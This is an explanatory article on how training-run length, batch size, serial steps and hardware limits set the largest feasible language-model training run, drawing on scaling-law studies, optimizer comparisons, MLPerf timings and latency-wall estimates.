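# How long an AI training run should last when more chips cannot speed it up

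## Why more chips cannot always replace more time

Training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, takes so much arithmetic that developers run many thousands of specialised chips for months. The largest runs usually last two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. A developer who wants a stronger model can use more chips or train for longer. Up to a point the two are interchangeable. Past that point extra chips add little, and the developer has to decide separately how long the run should last.

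The choice of run length matters most to an actor that already has a very large number of chips and wants to train the strongest model it can with them. This could be a big AI company, or a government that has pooled chips from many owners. If more chips could always replace more time, such an actor could train an enormous model in a week. How close it can get to that depends on what the chips have to do during a run, and in what order.

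### What happens during a training run

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The text is split into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. During training, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The chips then work backward through the model to find which way to change each weight to reduce the loss. Together, these directions are called the gradient. The chips then adjust all the weights slightly in those directions. Each such update is a step, and the batch size is the number of tokens used in it.

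The total number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size in tokens. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 7.1 trillion tokens, in batches of 4,096 sequences with 4,096 tokens each, which is about 16.8 million tokens per step and about 420,000 steps. For a fixed number of tokens, the developer's choice of batch size determines the number of steps. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that processed the same 6.3 trillion tokens in the first training phase. One used batches of 512 sequences and the other used batches of 1,024, so the first model needed twice as many steps.

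Training steps have to happen one after another, because each step needs the gradient at the current weights, and those weights do not exist until the previous update has finished. Within a step, different chips can process different sequences at the same time and average their gradients at the end, because the work on one sequence does not depend on the work on another.

A developer with extra chips can enlarge the batch and cover the same tokens in fewer steps. But Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the returns diminish, because the gradient from any batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. Doubling the batch makes the estimate more precise. While the estimate is still noisy, the added precision allows a correspondingly larger step. Once the estimate is good enough, more precision helps very little, and the developer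 would do better to take a second step. The critical batch size is the size beyond which a larger batch saves few steps and wastes much compute. Experimenters have measured it for a range of models.

### Compute as chips multiplied by time

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, that go into it. Erben and colleagues calculate it as

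compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilization × time

and the European Commission (2025) gives AI developers the same formula in its guidelines on which models fall under the EU's AI Act. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves. Language-model training usually reaches between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips stand idle while data moves through memory and while calculations they depend on are still unfinished.

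At 40% utilization, 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second perform about 3.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). That peak speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100 chip in the 16-bit number format common in training.

A million chips would do the same work in ten days only if utilization stayed at 40%. The formula is true of every run after the fact, but it doesn't predict what utilization a larger cluster will reach. If ten times as many chips ran at 4% utilization, the run would still take 100 days.

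### The two serial chains

Utilization falls partly because a training run contains two chains of work that must be done in order. The first is the chain of training steps, which must run one after another for the reason given above. The second is the chain of layers within each step. A model often has around a hundred layers, and each takes the output of the previous one as its input. The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) identifies these two chains as the main obstacle to ever larger runs, more fundamental than the speed of the chips or of the cables between them.

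Each layer's calculation takes some minimum time, because a chip needs a few microseconds to start even a tiny calculation and about as long again to send the result to a neighbouring chip. Multiplying that minimum by the number of layers, counted once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and then by the number of training steps gives the shortest time the run can take, however many chips it uses.

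Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing in general, expresses the same point. If a job consists of a serial part and a part that divides perfectly among chips, then

time on n times as many chips = serial time + (divisible time ÷ n).

Suppose a run takes 100 days, 5 of which go to serial work that can't be split among chips. Ten times as many chips would cut the run to 14.5 days, and a hundred times as many would cut it to just under 6, but no number of chips could cut it below 5. Real training runs take somewhat longer than under the simple form of Amdahl's law, because chips also spend time communicating, and that time grows as the developer splits the work into smaller pieces.

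Chips can split the work in four ways. They can take different parts of the batch (data parallelism), different parts of a layer's matrices (tensor parallelism), different layers (pipeline parallelism) or, in models where each token passes through only some of the weights, different groups of weights (expert parallelism). All four keep the steps and layers in the same order. Even pipeline parallelism, which runs many layers at once on different slices of the batch, sends each slice through every layer in turn.

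The gain from adding chips depends on the bottleneck. If it is the volume of data that chips have to exchange, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips run at half the utilization and deliver four times the compute per day. If the bottleneck is the minimum time per operation, doubling the number of chips halves utilization, so the extra chips add no compute.

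A parallelism ceiling is any limit on how many chips one run can use effectively. The minimum times are far too short to matter for runs of the present size, because they are measured in millionths of a second, while a single matrix multiplication in a current large run takes about a thousandth of a second or more. For a three-month run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph roughly estimate that serious utilization losses begin near 10^28 FLOP and that the latency wall, the size that no number of chips can exceed, is near 10^31 FLOP. Those are about 30 and 30,000 times the size of the example above. So the ceilings matter for an actor with far more chips than developers now put into one run, or one that wants to finish much faster than they do.

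### Why larger runs contain more steps

The serial chains matter because they get longer as runs grow. They lengthen because a larger compute budget is best split between a larger model and more tokens.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and their estimates come to about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier model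 with four times the parameters and about the same training compute, on nearly every evaluation.

Together, the two rules give compute ≈ 120 × parameters². The example run of 3.5×10^26 FLOP would then suit a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters, trained on 34 trillion tokens of text. With batches of 16.8 million tokens, training would take about two million steps, or one every 4.3 seconds for 100 days.

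Suppose the actor now has a hundred times as many chips and aims for a hundred times the compute in the same 100 days. The best model has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the tokens. If the batch size stays the same, there are ten times as many steps, so each must finish in 0.43 seconds. Each step also contains ten times the arithmetic, and the model is deeper, with nearly twice as many layers on the pattern that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' models. A larger batch would mean fewer steps and more time for each, so it matters a great deal whether the critical batch size grows with the size of the run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this question crucial and think researchers have neglected it.

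The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is old for this field, but it is used here because the models of how large a run can get depend on it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 on two newer collections of web text, which would cut the number of tokens by roughly a quarter for a given amount of compute. In practice, developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The European Commission's worked examples include a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. Overtraining a small model makes sense because it is cheaper to run afterwards, but it makes the serial problem worse. More tokens mean more steps, and a smaller model leaves less work within each step to divide among chips.

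Training on repeated data may also require more sequential steps. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, studied what happens when a developer runs out of fresh text and has to train on the same text many times. Small batches gave the best results, and even under a fixed deadline, a small batch on fewer chips could beat a large batch on more. Extrapolating to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens, Min estimates that getting close to the best attainable result could take over 20 years of sequential training. That figure deserves little weight, because the experiments behind it used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and at most 3 billion distinct tokens. It also assumes the goal is to learn nearly everything possible from a fixed body of text, which is more than an ordinary run aims for.

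### Why waiting also has value

Limits on how many chips a training run can use in parallel favour longer runs, because anyone with more chips than the limit can add compute to the run mainly by making it longer.

Progress in hardware and algorithms, however, favors shorter runs. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time to train but gives the developer better chips and training methods. The usual measure for comparing start dates is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP, a run that uses it has three times the effective compute of an equally large run that does not.

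Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Sevilla and colleagues' report, estimates that each year algorithms become about 3 times as efficient (with a plausible range of 2 to 6) and chips deliver about 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. If we count only the progress in algorithms, a developer with a fixed stock of chips and a deadline two years away would get 24 months' worth of effective compute by training for the full two years with today's methods. Waiting a year and training for a year with methods three times as efficient would yield 36 months' worth, but waiting 23 months and training for one month would yield only about 8.

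The example assumes that the actor cannot change its methods once the run has started. Sevilla and colleagues make a similar assumption about algorithms, though they allow for adding new chips midway. Waiting for better hardware helps only an actor that is still buying chips. An actor that relies on the chips it already has benefits from waiting only if algorithms improve.

Sevilla and colleagues also discuss developers who rent a small part of the chips on the market. The best plan for these developers is to wait as long as possible, then train very briefly on far more chips just before the deadline. This works only because their runs are small enough to spread across more chips. A run already at its parallelism ceiling cannot use extra chips to make up for a late start, so each month of waiting leaves one less month for training.

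Epoch AI calculates that training runs should last no more than about nine months, but its calculation includes no such ceiling. It sets the number of chips by the budget and assumes that compute grows in direct proportion to time. An actor with more chips than it can use at once may therefore have reason to train for longer than that. How much longer depends on how quickly the ceiling rises as the run gets longer.

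## Experiments on batch size: how far extra chips shorten a run

Extra chips shorten a run only as far as larger batches reduce the number of steps. Experimenters measure this by training the same model with many batch sizes and comparing how many steps and tokens each run needs to reach a given loss. For each batch size, they also have to find a good learning rate, the setting that scales how far each step moves the weights. That makes the experiments expensive, and most use models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

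### The 2018 relation between steps and tokens

In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for the trade-off, which Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, writes as

(K/Kmin − 1)(D/Dmin − 1) = 1.

Here K is the number of steps and D the number of tokens a run needs to reach a chosen loss. Kmin is the smallest possible K for that loss across all batch sizes, and Dmin is the smallest possible D. The critical batch size is Dmin/Kmin.

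Since D equals K times the batch size M, solving for K gives

K = Kmin + Dmin/M.

This has the same form as Amdahl's law. Kmin is the serial part, which extra chips cannot shorten, and Dmin/M is inversely proportional to the batch size. At the critical batch size the two parts are equal, so the run takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum tokens. At four times the critical size, it takes 1.25 times the minimum steps and five times the minimum tokens.

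Raising the batch size from the critical batch size to four times that size therefore cuts the number of steps by 37.5% (from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum). It also multiplies the tokens, and so the compute, by 2.5 (from 2 to 5 times the minimum). The developer needs four times as many chips to keep each step equally fast. The table shows the results for a run that would take 100 days at the critical batch size.

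| Batch size, relative to critical | Chips, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Tokens, relative to minimum | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 | 250 days |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100 days |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 62.5 days |
| 16 | 16 | 1.06 | 17 | 53 days |

This run would take at least 50 days however many chips it used. Below the critical batch size, extra chips save much more time relative to the compute they add. The first fourfold increase in the table saves 150 days and uses 1.6 times as much compute.

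Experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025), which Schaipp summarises, indicate that larger runs have a larger critical batch size. They scaled up models and training text together and found that most of the increase came from the additional text. When they held the number of tokens fixed, the curve of steps against batch size looked roughly the same for models of different sizes.

The usual explanation is that the gradient gets noisier relative to its size as the loss falls. A run on more tokens spends more of its time at low loss, where averaging over a larger batch still helps. Training a bigger model on the same number of tokens adds arithmetic that the developer can divide among chips within each step, but gives no reason to use a larger batch.

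### What changes under current training methods

Rearranged for tokens, the 2018 relation reads D = Dmin + M × Kmin, so it implies that a smaller batch always needs fewer tokens, all the way down to a batch of one. Schaipp points out that this conflicts with results for AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights). With AdamW, the best batch size for a fixed number of tokens is larger than one, and it grows with the number of tokens.

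Zhou, Huang and colleagues make the sharpest criticism in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). They studied a schedule in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. Three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, now use this schedule. They trained five models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 to 120 billion tokens, with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens.

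During the constant phase, the loss curves for different batch sizes crossed. The smaller batch needed fewer tokens to reach high losses, as the 2018 relation predicts, but below a certain loss the larger batch needed fewer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical batch size does not hold in this phase. They replace it with a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches the target loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches it with the fewest tokens. Both rise as the target loss falls.

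This conclusion is weaker because all the runs behind the fit used the same learning rate, whatever their batch size. A rate that suits a large batch can be too high for a small one, whose noisier gradients then keep the weights from settling. Some of the crossing could therefore come from the learning rate.

But a minimum batch size also turned up when experimenters did tune the learning rate. von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, trained models that repair corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. They ran 510 configurations, with five model sizes from 25 million to 570 million parameters and batches from about 16,000 to 1 million tokens. Their results for any given loss fit a modified version of the 2018 formula:

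((K/Kmin)^a − 1)((M/Mmin)^a − 1) = 1,

where Mmin is the minimum batch size and the exponent a was typically between 0.1 and 0.2.

The dispute about small batches matters little for an actor with more chips than it can easily use, because both of the newer formulas still contain a minimum number of steps, which is the limit such an actor runs into. The newer formulas do change how gradually that limit sets in. In the formula that von Rütte and colleagues fitted, quadrupling the batch from its most token-efficient size cuts the steps by 66% to 70% and uses only 18% to 35% more tokens. In the 2018 formula, quadrupling the batch from the critical size cuts the steps by only 37.5% and takes 2.5 times the compute. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since a run at the 2018 critical size already uses twice the minimum number of tokens.

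### A scaling law with a separate term for steps

Schaipp's own proposal predicts the final loss directly:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ.

N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps. The other letters are constants, which Schaipp fitted to 246 AdamW runs by Li and colleagues (2025). He held back another 54 runs for testing. The whole collection covers models from 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters, batches from 32,000 to 4.2 million tokens, and training lengths from 900 to about 1.5 million steps.

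The earlier scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues has a single term for training data. Schaipp splits it into B/M^β, which depends on the batch size M, and C/K^γ, which depends on the number of steps K. More chips allow a larger batch, which shrinks the first term toward zero but doesn't change the second. With a fixed number of steps, the loss therefore can't fall below E + A/N^α + C/K^γ, however large the batch. A larger model lowers this limit but also makes each step take longer.

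With the fitted values C = 4.27 and γ = 0.182, the steps term is 0.80 after 10,000 steps, 0.53 after 100,000 and 0.35 after a million. The term is substantial compared with the runs' final losses, which were between 2.1 and 3.1. It also shrinks very slowly, because halving it takes about 45 times as many steps.

A run can still be far above the floor. In a run of a million steps with batches of 30 million tokens, the batch term is about 0.45 (with B = 4.9 and β = 0.139), and the two terms add up to about 0.80. A run of 10,000 steps with an infinitely large batch would end at the same loss, so in theory unlimited chips could cut the number of steps a hundredfold. The table gives the intermediate cases, starting from the batch size that makes best use of a given number of tokens.

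| Batch size, relative to optimal | Steps to the same loss | Tokens, and so compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 0.08 | 5.3 |
| no limit | 0.01 | no limit |

The table's upper rows are much more reliable than its lower ones. Schaipp warns that the law, which has seven constants fitted to 246 runs, does not match losses closely enough to reliably predict the result of a run with the wrong batch size. He therefore fitted a separate curve for each combination of model size and number of tokens. On those curves, the largest batch size that wastes at most 5% of the compute is roughly four times the smallest. That agrees well with the table's row for twice the optimal batch, and the row for four times the optimal batch is close to what von Rütte and colleagues' formula gives for diffusion models.

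Further out there is reason to expect worse. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), a paper on an optimizer that needs no learning-rate schedule, reports a "cliff" for ordinary AdamW at 4 million tokens per batch, where the loss suddenly gets much worse. A smooth power law contains no cliffs. (The experimenters tuned the learning rate at 1 million tokens and adjusted it by a formula for other sizes, so better tuning might move the cliff.)

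The law's other terms also have problems. In the fit to Li and colleagues' runs, E comes out at practically zero, which can't be right because no model can predict text perfectly. A second set of runs, from the OpenEuroLLM project, gives quite different values for A and α. Schaipp advises against relying on the law to divide compute between model size and text. It seems safer to use it to predict how batch size and steps grow with tokens, where it agrees well with Li and colleagues' direct measurements.

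### How many steps a larger run needs

The optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, is different from the critical batch size. A developer short of compute or text would choose the optimal size, while one short of time would use a larger batch to finish in fewer steps, at the expense of more compute. The critical size is a rough guide to how large the batch can get before the extra compute becomes substantial.

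Minimising the three-term law for a fixed number of tokens gives an optimal batch of

M = 0.667 × D^0.566.

The number of steps is D/M, so it grows as D^0.434. A run on a hundred times as many tokens would use batches 13.6 times as large and take about 7.4 times as many steps. The exponent is the same for a developer who always uses a fixed multiple of the optimal batch, such as four times, because this changes the number of steps only by a constant factor.

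This eases the problem for the actor who wants to use a hundred times the compute in the same 100 days. If the batch grows at the optimal rate, the tenfold increase in tokens takes only 2.7 times as many steps, so each step can last 1.6 seconds instead of the 0.43 seconds allowed with a fixed batch. Growing the batch this way also increases the size of the largest run that given hardware can finish in a given time.

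The exponent is uncertain, though, and that matters over such a range. Schaipp compares his result with those of Li and colleagues, Bergsma and colleagues (2025) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024). The steps column in the table is calculated from the batch column.

| Fit | Optimal batch grows as | Steps grow as | Steps for 100 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | D^0.383 | D^0.617 | 17 times |
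| Schaipp, on Li and colleagues' runs | D^0.566 | D^0.434 | 7.4 times |
| Li and colleagues | D^0.571 | D^0.429 | 7.2 times |
| DeepSeek | D^0.688 | D^0.312 | 4.2 times |
| Schaipp, on OpenEuroLLM's runs | D^0.69 | D^0.31 | 4.2 times |
| von Rütte and colleagues (diffusion models) | D^0.82 | D^0.18 | 2.3 times |

The near-identical results for Li and colleagues' runs don't confirm each other, because they come from the same data. The estimate also depends on which runs are included. When Schaipp fitted a curve directly to the best batch sizes in those data, he got an exponent of 0.584, but it dropped to 0.468 when he left out the runs with the most tokens for each model size. His three-term law was less sensitive, and gave about the same exponent even when he kept only two batch sizes for each combination of model and text.

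Frontier runs are far larger than any run in these experiments. For the example run on 34 trillion tokens, Schaipp's formula gives an optimal batch of about 30 million tokens, seven times the largest batch in the runs used to fit it. The model would have about 1,600 times as many parameters as the largest one in those runs. For the same run, DeepSeek's formula gives a batch of 175 million tokens, and Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives 19 million with sequences of 4,096 tokens. The run would take about 200,000 steps with DeepSeek's batch and 1.8 million with Bergsma and colleagues'. The experiments give good reason to think that the number of steps grows more slowly than the number of tokens, but they leave the number of steps in a frontier run uncertain by nearly a factor of ten.

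### Optimizers that work with larger batches

All the autoregressive fits above assume AdamW or a close relative. Other optimizers may do better with large batches, and the leading candidate is Muon. AdamW scales the change to each weight separately, whereas Muon works on whole matrices of weights and evens out the size of the update across directions.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has the largest comparison, using a model with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active per token) trained on a trillion tokens. Muon, with twice AdamW's batch size, reached a lower loss without the sudden spikes that occurred with AdamW. That halves the number of steps with no drop in quality. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because Muon was already better at the smaller batch size and only the large-batch runs started with a gradual increase in batch size.

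*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that varied only the batch size, with the learning rate retuned for each one. The model had 208 million parameters and was trained on 10.4 billion tokens with a variant of Muon that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. The best loss varied by no more than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and at 2 million it was still within 0.004. The run with the largest batch took about 5,200 steps, an eighth as many as the run with the smallest.

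Schaipp's law predicts that the same change of batch size would raise AdamW's loss by 0.06 to 0.07. The comparison is crude because the two sets of runs used different text and training settings, and the law is weak on this kind of prediction. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Muon's advantage is real.

Muon also requires extra calculations. According to *Turbo-Muon* (2025), these typically add 10% to 20% to the running time when each chip handles only a small part of the batch, which is likely when an actor spreads one run over very many chips.

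It is unclear whether Muon changes how fast the usable batch grows with tokens or just multiplies it by a constant. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* leaves the question to future work because of the cost, and Schaipp has not fitted his law to Muon runs. A constant factor would be useful but limited. If the number of steps grows as D^0.434, where D is the number of tokens, halving the steps once makes up for a fivefold increase in tokens.

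Smaller changes than switching optimizers can also affect the limit. The schedule-free method in *ScheduleFree+* originally reached its limit at 2 million tokens per batch, half of AdamW's. Adding momentum, which blends each gradient with those of earlier steps, raised the limit to match AdamW's.

### Growing the batch during the run

The useful batch size rises as the loss falls, so a constant batch is too large at the start of a run or too small at the end. Many developers therefore increase the batch size during the run. *LIBRA* (2026) lists some of their schedules: Llama 3's batch grew from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million, MiniMax-01's from 16 million to 128 million in four stages, and DeepSeek-V3's from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens. *Seesaw* (2025) describes such schedules as based on trial and error, with little theory behind them.

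Increasing the batch size during training saves steps compared with keeping it small. Merrill and colleagues, whose result *LIBRA* cites, measured the critical batch size during training and doubled the batch size when the critical size had grown larger than the current batch. Their one-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

Starting with a small batch and switching to a large one saves tokens compared with using the large batch throughout. In the experiments in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026), the loss quickly dropped after the switch to where it would have been with the large batch from the start. The final loss and the number of steps were the same, and the early part of the run used far fewer tokens. The effect appeared in models of up to 1.1 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve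 in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), a run that increased its batch size from 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens came close to the loss of a run that used 7.8 million throughout, with about a quarter of the tokens.

With a fixed number of chips, fewer tokens also mean a shorter run. For an actor with so many chips that a smaller batch no longer makes a step faster, the late switch saves compute but no time. It doesn't change the minimum number of steps, but it reduces the compute needed to get near that minimum, which could be well below the factor of 2.5 in the 2018 example.

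A batch-size schedule can even add steps. Zhou and colleagues compared a constant batch of 4 million tokens with one that rose from 2 million to 4, 5 and then 6 million at intervals of 125 billion tokens. The growing batch gave a lower loss throughout, but its first 500 billion tokens took about 140,000 steps, against 125,000 for the constant batch.

All of this concerns pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model generates answers and learns from their scores. A larger batch can save time in this phase even without extra chips, because the time to generate answers grows more slowly than the number of answers. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that larger batches cut the time to reach a target score on fixed hardware by up to 29%, after retuning the learning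 rate.

### Timed runs of one job on more and more chips

Counting steps leaves out the time chips spend communicating. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, reflects both the number of steps and the communication time, because companies train a specified model to a specified quality and report how long it took. One of its jobs is part of the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and several companies have run this job on clusters of different sizes.

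In the round published in November 2026, Google reported a time of 1.70 minutes on 8,192 of its own Ironwood chips. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report, gives Google's times on smaller clusters and Nvidia's times on its GB300 chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran the same job on GB300 chips for the June round. The last column of the table shows the speed gained per added chip, relative to the average speed per chip in that company's smallest cluster.

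| Company and chip | Chips | Minutes | Speed-up | Value of each added chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 1 | |
| | 4,096 | 2.62 | 1.92 | 92% |
| | 8,192 | 1.70 | 2.96 | 52% |
| Nvidia, GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 1 | |
| | 10,240 | 1.38 | 5.82 | 54% |
| CoreWeave, GB300 (June) | 2,048 | 5.54 | 1 | |
| | 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79 | 79% |
| | 8,192 | 2.02 | 2.74 | 47% |

Up to about a thousand chips, adding chips shortens the run almost proportionally. Google ran the job on 256 GB300 chips in 31.96 minutes, almost exactly four times as long as Nvidia needed with 1,024. Beyond 4,096 chips, each added chip contributes about half as much as the early ones. Nvidia's largest run used 72% more total chip time than its run on 1,024 chips.

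The reports don't give the batch sizes, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the loss comes from larger batches and how much from communication. A developer also can't use them to predict where returns would start to fall in a real run, because the benchmark job is so much smaller. It uses 8,000 to 17,000 chip-minutes, whereas a hundred days on 100,000 chips is 14 billion, about a million times as much.

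A job that short covers few tokens, and the useful batch size grows with the number of tokens. A run on trillions of tokens should therefore be able to use many more chips than the benchmark suggests before their value halves. But the benchmark is too optimistic in another respect, because a cluster running for two minutes can easily avoid the broken chips and interruptions that slow down a run of several months, and because companies tune their entries to finish as fast as possible.

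Faster chips avoid the batch problem because they shorten each step without changing the number of tokens in it. In the November round, 1,024 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips finished the job in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. This is in line with the gain of "up to 2x" that NVIDIA (2026) advertises.

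## Hardware models: how the largest feasible run grows with its length

The benchmark runs took minutes and used about ten thousand chips at most. Nobody will tie up millions of chips for months just to find out where the gains stop, so estimates for very large runs come from calculation. The most detailed is a model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published in November 2024. It combines the speeds of real chips and networks with rules for how model size, amount of text and batch size grow together to calculate the largest run that fits into a given time, usually three months.

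The model gives two limits on the size of a training run. The latency wall is the largest size that any number of chips can reach. The utilization cliff is a much smaller size, above which moving data between and within chips starts to cut utilization sharply.

### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications on Nvidia's A100 chip and found that even very small ones took about 4.5 microseconds. They assume a minimum of 9 microseconds per multiplication when communication between chips is included.

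They simplify a language model to a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each. With the forward and backward passes, a step contains at least four multiplications per layer in sequence:

minimum time per step = 4 × layers × 9 microseconds.

With 100 layers, a step takes 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. If each batch holds 4 million tokens, the run covers 8.6 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 430 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2×10^31 FLOP.

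In general, the largest model that fits into a run is

N = (M × t) ÷ (80 × L × τ),

where M is the batch size in tokens, t the length of the run, L the number of layers and τ the minimum time of 9 microseconds. The 80 comes from four multiplications per layer and 20 tokens per parameter. Compute is 120 × N², so the latency wall is proportional to (M/L × t/τ)².

The compute of the largest feasible run grows with the square of its length. A run that lasts twice as long has room for twice as many steps, so it can train a model twice as large on twice as many tokens, which takes four times as much compute.

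The wall is inversely proportional to the number of tokens per parameter. A developer with spare chips could therefore get past 2×10^31 FLOP by training a larger model on less text than would be best for it. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* dismisses this option because it gains less capability per unit of compute. In a separate report on how far training can scale by 2030, Epoch AI calculated that this option would reduce loss only slightly.

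### The utilization cliff

Chips start waiting for data long before steps reach their minimum time. The arithmetic needed to multiply two square matrices grows with the cube of their width, but the amount of data to move grows only with the square. Spreading a multiplication over more chips gives each chip a smaller piece, and its arithmetic shrinks faster than its data. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers does about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, so it needs matrices about 900 wide to stay busy. The network between servers is slower than a chip's own memory, so splitting work between servers requires even larger pieces.

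There is thus a smallest piece of work that a chip can do without waiting. Dividing the work that can happen at the same time into pieces of that size gives the number of chips a run can use without much loss. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that

chips usable without loss ∝ batch size × parameters ÷ layers.

A larger batch or larger matrices can be split into more pieces. Adding layers reduces the number of pieces, because keeping every layer's chips busy requires cutting the batch into at least two slices per layer, so each slice has fewer tokens in a deeper model.

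At the cliff, compute equals this number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the run. If the ratio of batch size to layers stays constant, the number of chips grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while the compute needed for training grows with the square of the number of parameters. The parameter count must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the run. The number of usable chips then grows in proportion to the length too, so compute grows with the square of the length, as it does at the latency wall.

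For H100s in servers of eight, the three-month limit is about 2×10^28 FLOP. A run of that size would train a model with 13 trillion parameters on 260 trillion tokens, using 2.6 million chips at peak speed.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a fuller simulation, with several levels of memory and network, that tries every way of dividing the work and picks the fastest. They define the cliff as the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s, the simulation puts the cliff at 2×10^28 FLOP for ordinary models and 7×10^28 for sparse ones, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. These results agree with the simple formula, which is a good check on the arithmetic. But both calculations use similar assumptions about batches and layers, and most of the uncertainty comes from those assumptions.

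Faster data movement alone would still leave the cliff below the wall. With two slices per layer, the busy schedule needs at least 12 minimum times per layer in each step, compared with 4 for the fastest possible schedule. The largest model it can train in time is therefore a third as big as the fastest schedule allows and takes a ninth of the compute, or about 3×10^30 FLOP in three months. Developers can train larger models in time only by letting chips stand idle.

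### Limits for runs of different lengths

The table's two limits for three months come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. The other rows are calculated from the square law, using 30-day months. The chip counts are also calculated, and assume H100s running at peak speed. In practice chips run slower, so a run of the given size would take more of them.

| Length of run | Utilization cliff (FLOP) | Chips at the cliff | Latency wall (FLOP) |
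|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.5×10^26 | 290,000 | 2.5×10^29 |
| 1 month | 2.2×10^27 | 860,000 | 2.2×10^30 |
| 3 months | 2×10^28 | 2.6 million | 2×10^31 |
| 9 months | 1.8×10^29 | 7.7 million | 1.8×10^32 |
| 18 months | 7.2×10^29 | 15 million | 7.2×10^32 |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, because the calculation squares the errors in most of the inputs. The ratios between the rows are more reliable than the absolute figures, since a wrong chip speed or minimum time would multiply every row by the same factor.

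Chips and time are substitutes well below the cliff, but at the cliff they are complements, because a longer run can also make use of more chips. An actor with 7.7 million H100s can use only 860,000 of them without loss in a one-month run, but can use them all in a nine-month run. The longer run has 81 times the compute because it lasts nine times as long and uses nine times as many chips.

The square law describes the limits, though, and a cluster too small to reach them doesn't follow it. An actor with 500,000 H100s is below the cliff for any run longer than about 18 days, so doubling the length of such a run only doubles its compute.

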